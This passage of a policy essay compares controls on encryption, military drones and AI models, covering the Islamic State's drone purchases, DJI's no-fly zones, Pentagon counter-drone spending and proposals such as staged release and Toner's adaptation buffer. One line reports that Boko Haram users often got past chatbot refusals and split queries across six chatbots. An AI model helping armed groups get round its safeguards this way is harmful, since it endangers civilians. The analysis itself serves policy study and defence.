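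Export controls may have kept strong encryption out of some ordinary foreign products for a few years, but nobody has shown that this hindered an armed group. The harm to everyone else's security is better documented. In 2015 researchers found that many websites and browsers still accepted the weak keys designed for export, and that an attacker could trick them into using one.

The missile rules failed for a different reason. The Missile Technology Control Regime is a voluntary arrangement among 35 countries, and its strictest category covers drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) describes a "strong presumption to deny" exports of these drones. A quadcopter that carries a grenade for a few kilometres falls far below the threshold. Iran, which supplied larger drones to Hezbollah,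 Hamas and the Houthis, doesn't belong to the regime.

The Missile Technology Control Regime probably slowed the spread of large armed drones among states until China began exporting them. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) counts three countries with armed drones before 2011 and 18 more that obtained them by 2019. *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022), a statistical study, attributes the greater spread among non-democracies after 2011 to China's entry into the export market. China is not a member of the regime, though it says it follows the guidelines. The United States loosened its reading of the rules in 2020 and again in September 2025, partly because American manufacturers were losing sales.

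Horowitz (2017) concluded that export rules can't control a technology as common as aircraft. CNAS's *Drones aren't missiles, so don't regulate them like they are* (2017) acknowledges that the same rules had more success with long-range ballistic missiles. Those missiles have few makers and no civilian customers, the conditions under which Horowitz expects a technology to spread slowly.

### Stopping the Islamic State's drones

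The Islamic State bought its drones and parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries (Rassler 2018, *The Islamic State and Drones*). On a single day in March 2015, one buyer placed twelve orders for the same batch of drone parts with one company. The orders were worth more than $16,000 and were going to a Turkish town about an hour's drive from territory the group held. A retailer that reviewed the day's orders together might have questioned them.

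The few checks anyone made did work. Another company cancelled an order because the delivery address didn't match the payment account, and Turkish officials held a shipment of rocket test equipment and sent it back. But the buyer had other suppliers. After he was killed in Syria in December 2015, his brother rebuilt the network through a new company in Spain, which operated until police in Spain and Bangladesh arrested its members in September 2017. Sanctions took even longer. The Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon* describes a Turkish front company that handled over $500,000 of drone-related business for the group in the first half of 2016. The US Treasury did not sanction it until 2018.

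DJI acted only after the attacks had become frequent. The first reports of its software no-fly zones in Iraq and Syria date from late April 2017, according to Engadget's *DJI grounded its drones in Iraq and Syria to lock out extremists* (2017). In May, DJI announced that it would cut the video link and shorten the range of any drone whose owner did not log in to activate it. The company did not expect the zones to stop a determined enemy. In Vice's *Why Is Drone Manufacturer DJI Trying to Fight ISIS?*, a spokesman called them "an advisory system" and said people could find ways around them online.

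DJI's limits on flying in Iraq also affected lawful users. A journalist who wanted to fly there had to ask the company for an exception, which could take several days. Iraqi troops had by then copied the Islamic State and were dropping bombs from small drones, so the limits could have hindered them too. A company can also drop a voluntary control when its interests change. DJI has since stopped blocking flights over American airports and military bases. Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* quotes the company's explanation that drones in the United States must now broadcast an identifying signal, which lets the authorities enforce the rules.

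The Islamic State's drone campaign collapsed within months of its peak in spring 2017, and observers reported only seven sightings of its drones that September. DJI's restrictions on its drones may have contributed, but during the same months American aircraft destroyed drone depots, workshops and pilot schools and killed eight commanders, and the group lost Mosul. The September arrests came too late to explain the collapse. The Combating Terrorism Center attributes the scale of the campaign to the group's territory, specialists, money and suppliers. Attacks on the group therefore probably did more to reduce the drone campaign than DJI's restrictions, although nobody can separate their effects.

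### Counter-drone defence after 2016

After 2016 the Pentagon spent heavily on systems that could be used against drones, but mostly on weapons it was already buying. Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025), in *Countering the Swarm*, estimate that it spent over $11 billion on such systems in 2018. Army and Navy purchases of expensive air and missile defences drove the increase. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4.2 million, while a DJI Mavic drone costs about $2,000. In July 2017 the Army signed its first contract for a system designed to stop small drones, worth $16 million. That year it also sent the Coyote, a small interceptor that costs about $126,500, to the Middle East.

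After the Islamic State's drone attacks stopped, funding shifted away from defences against small drones. The Army spent $302 million on them in 2019 and only around $70 million in 2020 and 2021. It bought 172 Coyote interceptors in 2022 and 203 in 2023.

In October 2023 militias backed by Iran began attacking American bases in Iraq, Syria and Jordan. By February 2024 they had carried out more than 170 strikes with drones, rockets and mortars, killing three Americans and wounding 150. Coyote interceptors were the most effective weapon against the drones. When the attacks began, about six years had passed since the Islamic State's campaign collapsed, roughly as long as the Pentagon's counter-drone programme took to reach full production. The Pentagon had let the effort lapse, which caused much of the shortage in 2023.

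Fielded defences also wear out. The Congressional Budget Office's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, published in July 2026, puts the service life of counter-drone equipment at four to five years. If a replacement takes six years to develop, work has to start one or two years before the first version enters service. The office estimates that equipment for a layered defence costs about $74 million for one base, plus running costs. That is the price of about 37,000 Mavic drones. Equipping a hundred bases would cost $7.4 billion, again plus running costs.

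Small Wars Journal's *America Isn't Ready for a Drone War* (2026) summarises a February article in which Pettyjohn and Campbell still found weaknesses in detecting drones, responding in time and shooting them down at a reasonable cost.

### Where somebody can intervene in AI

A developer can withhold a model or release it in stages. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) recommends staged release because it gives the rest of society time to prepare. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to selected companies and software maintainers so they could fix the flaws before others exploited them.

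How much time a developer gains depends on its rivals. If several companies are close to the same capability, the release lag R is the shortest of theirs:

R = min(R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ)

Suppose three companies would release equivalent models 4, 6 and 9 months after the first demonstration. If the first company waits an extra year, the capability still becomes available in month 6, a delay of only two months. If all three wait an extra year, the delay is 12 months. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that the leading laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can write rules. This is true of a laboratory with a clear lead, but much less so when competitors are a few months behind.

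Companies can change safeguards on hosted models within days, faster than any other control in this section. Boko Haram's trained users often got past refusals, but a company can study how they did it and adjust the model. As with Twitter's suspensions, such changes may limit how much a group gains without preventing its first use.

Account checks face the same problem as the drone retailers' checks. Boko Haram's contacts outside Nigeria helped pay for its subscriptions, so checking the payer would turn up a contact with a plausible address rather than a commander. In 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government identity document before they could use some of its most advanced models through its developer interface. This makes it harder to open many accounts, but it won't catch a sympathiser with genuine papers. Companies would have a better chance of spotting such groups if they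 compared suspicious patterns with one another, because a group that spreads its questions over six chatbots, as Boko Haram did, may look harmless to each company.

Blocking a whole region's access to AI models would be simpler but worse. In north-east Nigeria, a block would cut off doctors, teachers, aid workers and the officials fighting Boko Haram, while Boko Haram's foreign contacts could still ask questions for the group.

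Nobody can recall published model weights, so any control has to come before release. Delaying publication extends the gap between closed and open-weight models, currently several months, but the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which American and European rules don't reach. Agreement between the United States and China would therefore matter more on this issue than on any other. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* introduces essays on whether the two countries could coordinate against misuse of AI by non-state groups, written by American and Chinese members of an unofficial dialogue. The dialogue has not produced an agreement that would bind developers.

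Hardware controls do little against small users. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, thinks chip export controls can limit who builds the huge computing clusters that train frontier models, but calls them useless for stopping someone from stacking eight processors in a basement. For very large open-weight models, it may be better to place checks at the companies that rent out computers than at chip factories.

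Defenders can speed up their work whichever AI model an armed group uses, but the time available differs greatly by task. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, while a hospital or power station may need years to replace equipment that can't be updated. Under the earlier assumptions, an armed group would need about ten months to use a new cyber capability, so a hospital that needs 18 months to prepare would be ready eight months too late (a net window of minus eight months).

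### The rules in force in 2026

Most AI safety rules in force in 2026 target large disasters, rather than the smaller-scale help that Boko Haram got from chatbots. The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. The accompanying code of practice names four such risks: cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

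Advice on how many fighters to send on a raid falls outside both lists. Companies' terms of use forbid it, but a jihadist group has no reason to respect a private contract. The high threshold is reasonable, because a law that covered every question about motorcycles or maps would require companies to police ordinary conversation. But it leaves companies' voluntary safeguards as the only protection against most of what armed groups are known to have done with chatbots.

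The Pentagon created a counter-drone body, Task Force 401, in 2025. Pettyjohn, quoted in Breaking Defense, thinks it has stronger buying powers than the office it replaced but concentrates on the United States, where the laws and the best defences differ from those abroad. The task force has requested more than $580 million for research and development in 2027 (Defense Daily, *Pentagon’s Counter-Drone Task Force Seeks More Than $580 Million For R&D*).

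### Slow the spread or use the delay

Some people who worry about AI misuse want to treat dangerous models like nuclear material. As Toner describes it, their strategy is to track advanced chips, lock up model weights and build safeguards into models to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists indefinitely. The argument is that even one attack could kill thousands or millions of people, so a defence that usually works isn't good enough.

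Toner accepts most of that worry but rejects the remedy. Her main objection is that aiming a policy at the frontier is different from aiming it at a fixed level of capability. The frontier, meaning the best model at any given moment, keeps getting more expensive to reach, so governments can watch the few organisations able to reach it. A fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, keeps getting cheaper once somebody has reached it. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

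Controls on a fixed capability therefore have to cover more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under scrutiny for the traces in the soil. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that nuclear controls took a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and were enforceable only because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

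Toner proposes using the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which defenders know what bad actors will soon be able to do. In that time, governments could warn the operators of power and water systems, build the best models into defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. She offers these as sketches and says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. The buffer gets longer if companies delay wide release or forecasters spot a capability sooner.

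Her buffer ends when the model becomes widely available, so for most armed groups it understates how long governments and companies have to act. The groups still have to get access, learn to use the model and organise, which accounts for 36 of the 42 months in the middle forecast. For cyberattacks, her buffer covers nearly all the time available.

Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoiding harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. Against cyberterrorism, avoidance includes detecting intruders early, defence includes finding and patching flaws with AI, and remedy includes backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the electricity grid. Remedies are useful even when forecasts are this uncertain, because a backup generator works whether the attack comes in five months or ten years, and whether or not the attacker used AI. Threatening punishment, another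 form of avoidance, is less effective against armed groups because their members already risk prison or death.

The most serious objection to adaptation is that it may take longer than the delay lasts. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Toner concedes that her approach could fail if several new threats arrive within a few years, or if somebody finds a way to make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

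Neither proposal solves the problem of cost. The governments that face the most armed groups are often among the poorest, and many cannot afford $74 million per base. The Combating Terrorism Center expects groups to have the best chance of using drones on a large scale where security forces have few resources and little counter-drone equipment. Even if American power companies use an adaptation buffer well, it may do nothing for a garrison in northern Mali.

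Adaptation can also burden lawful users. Bernardi and colleagues list proof of humanity for social media accounts as a measure against election manipulation, but it would make life harder for dissidents who need to be anonymous. Restrictions on models, such as a filter that blocks virology questions, may hinder terrorists, but they also hinder the students and scientists who work on disease.

The two camps are closer than they sound. Toner reports that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want open releases of new capabilities delayed by a year or two and defenders given time to prepare, which is nearly her own position. The hospital example shows why both delay and preparation matter. With a net window of minus eight months, a 12-month delay by every developer would leave the hospital four months to spare. But if the hospital didn't use the extra year to prepare, the delay would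 only postpone the attack.

### Copying armed groups' speed

Governments have more control over their own defence time than over other people's technology, so many officials would rather shorten that time than delay the technology. Cutting D by a month improves the net window as much as delaying every AI developer in the world by a month. Halving the six-year counter-drone timeline would change the net window in the middle forecast from minus 30 months to plus six. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Push Pentagon to Speed Small Drone Use* reports that in July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to "speed up the timeline of rapid innovation".

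One argument against copying armed groups' speed is that armies would also have some of their accidents. ISWAP lost eighteen fighters teaching its riders to jump trenches, and no elected government could justify such training to the families. Counter-drone weapons can also hurt bystanders. According to the Congressional Budget Office, bullets that miss a drone fall back to earth, and a laser that misses can blind somebody or damage a satellite. When AI proposes targets, the officer who approves the strike is often the last safeguard, and a hurried approval can kill the wrong person.

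Skipping tests doesn't always save time. In 2024 the Army sent four laser weapons to the Middle East to defend bases, and soldiers found them cumbersome and ineffective. Pettyjohn and Campbell suspect that too little testing beforehand was partly to blame. They also criticise the Pentagon's tests for using unrealistic imitations of enemy drones, which give commanders false confidence in the defences.

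Earlier testing would probably have shortened the American programme, which suggests a safer way for an army to save time. About 13 months passed between the emergency funding of June 2016 and the Army's first contract for a purpose-built system. The Pentagon took another 31 months to open a joint office to choose among the competing designs. In between, the services developed dozens of prototypes, some of them duplicates that couldn't work together, and nobody compared them systematically. The office opened in February 2020, assessed 40 technologies and endorsed eight, some of which were in full production by 2022.
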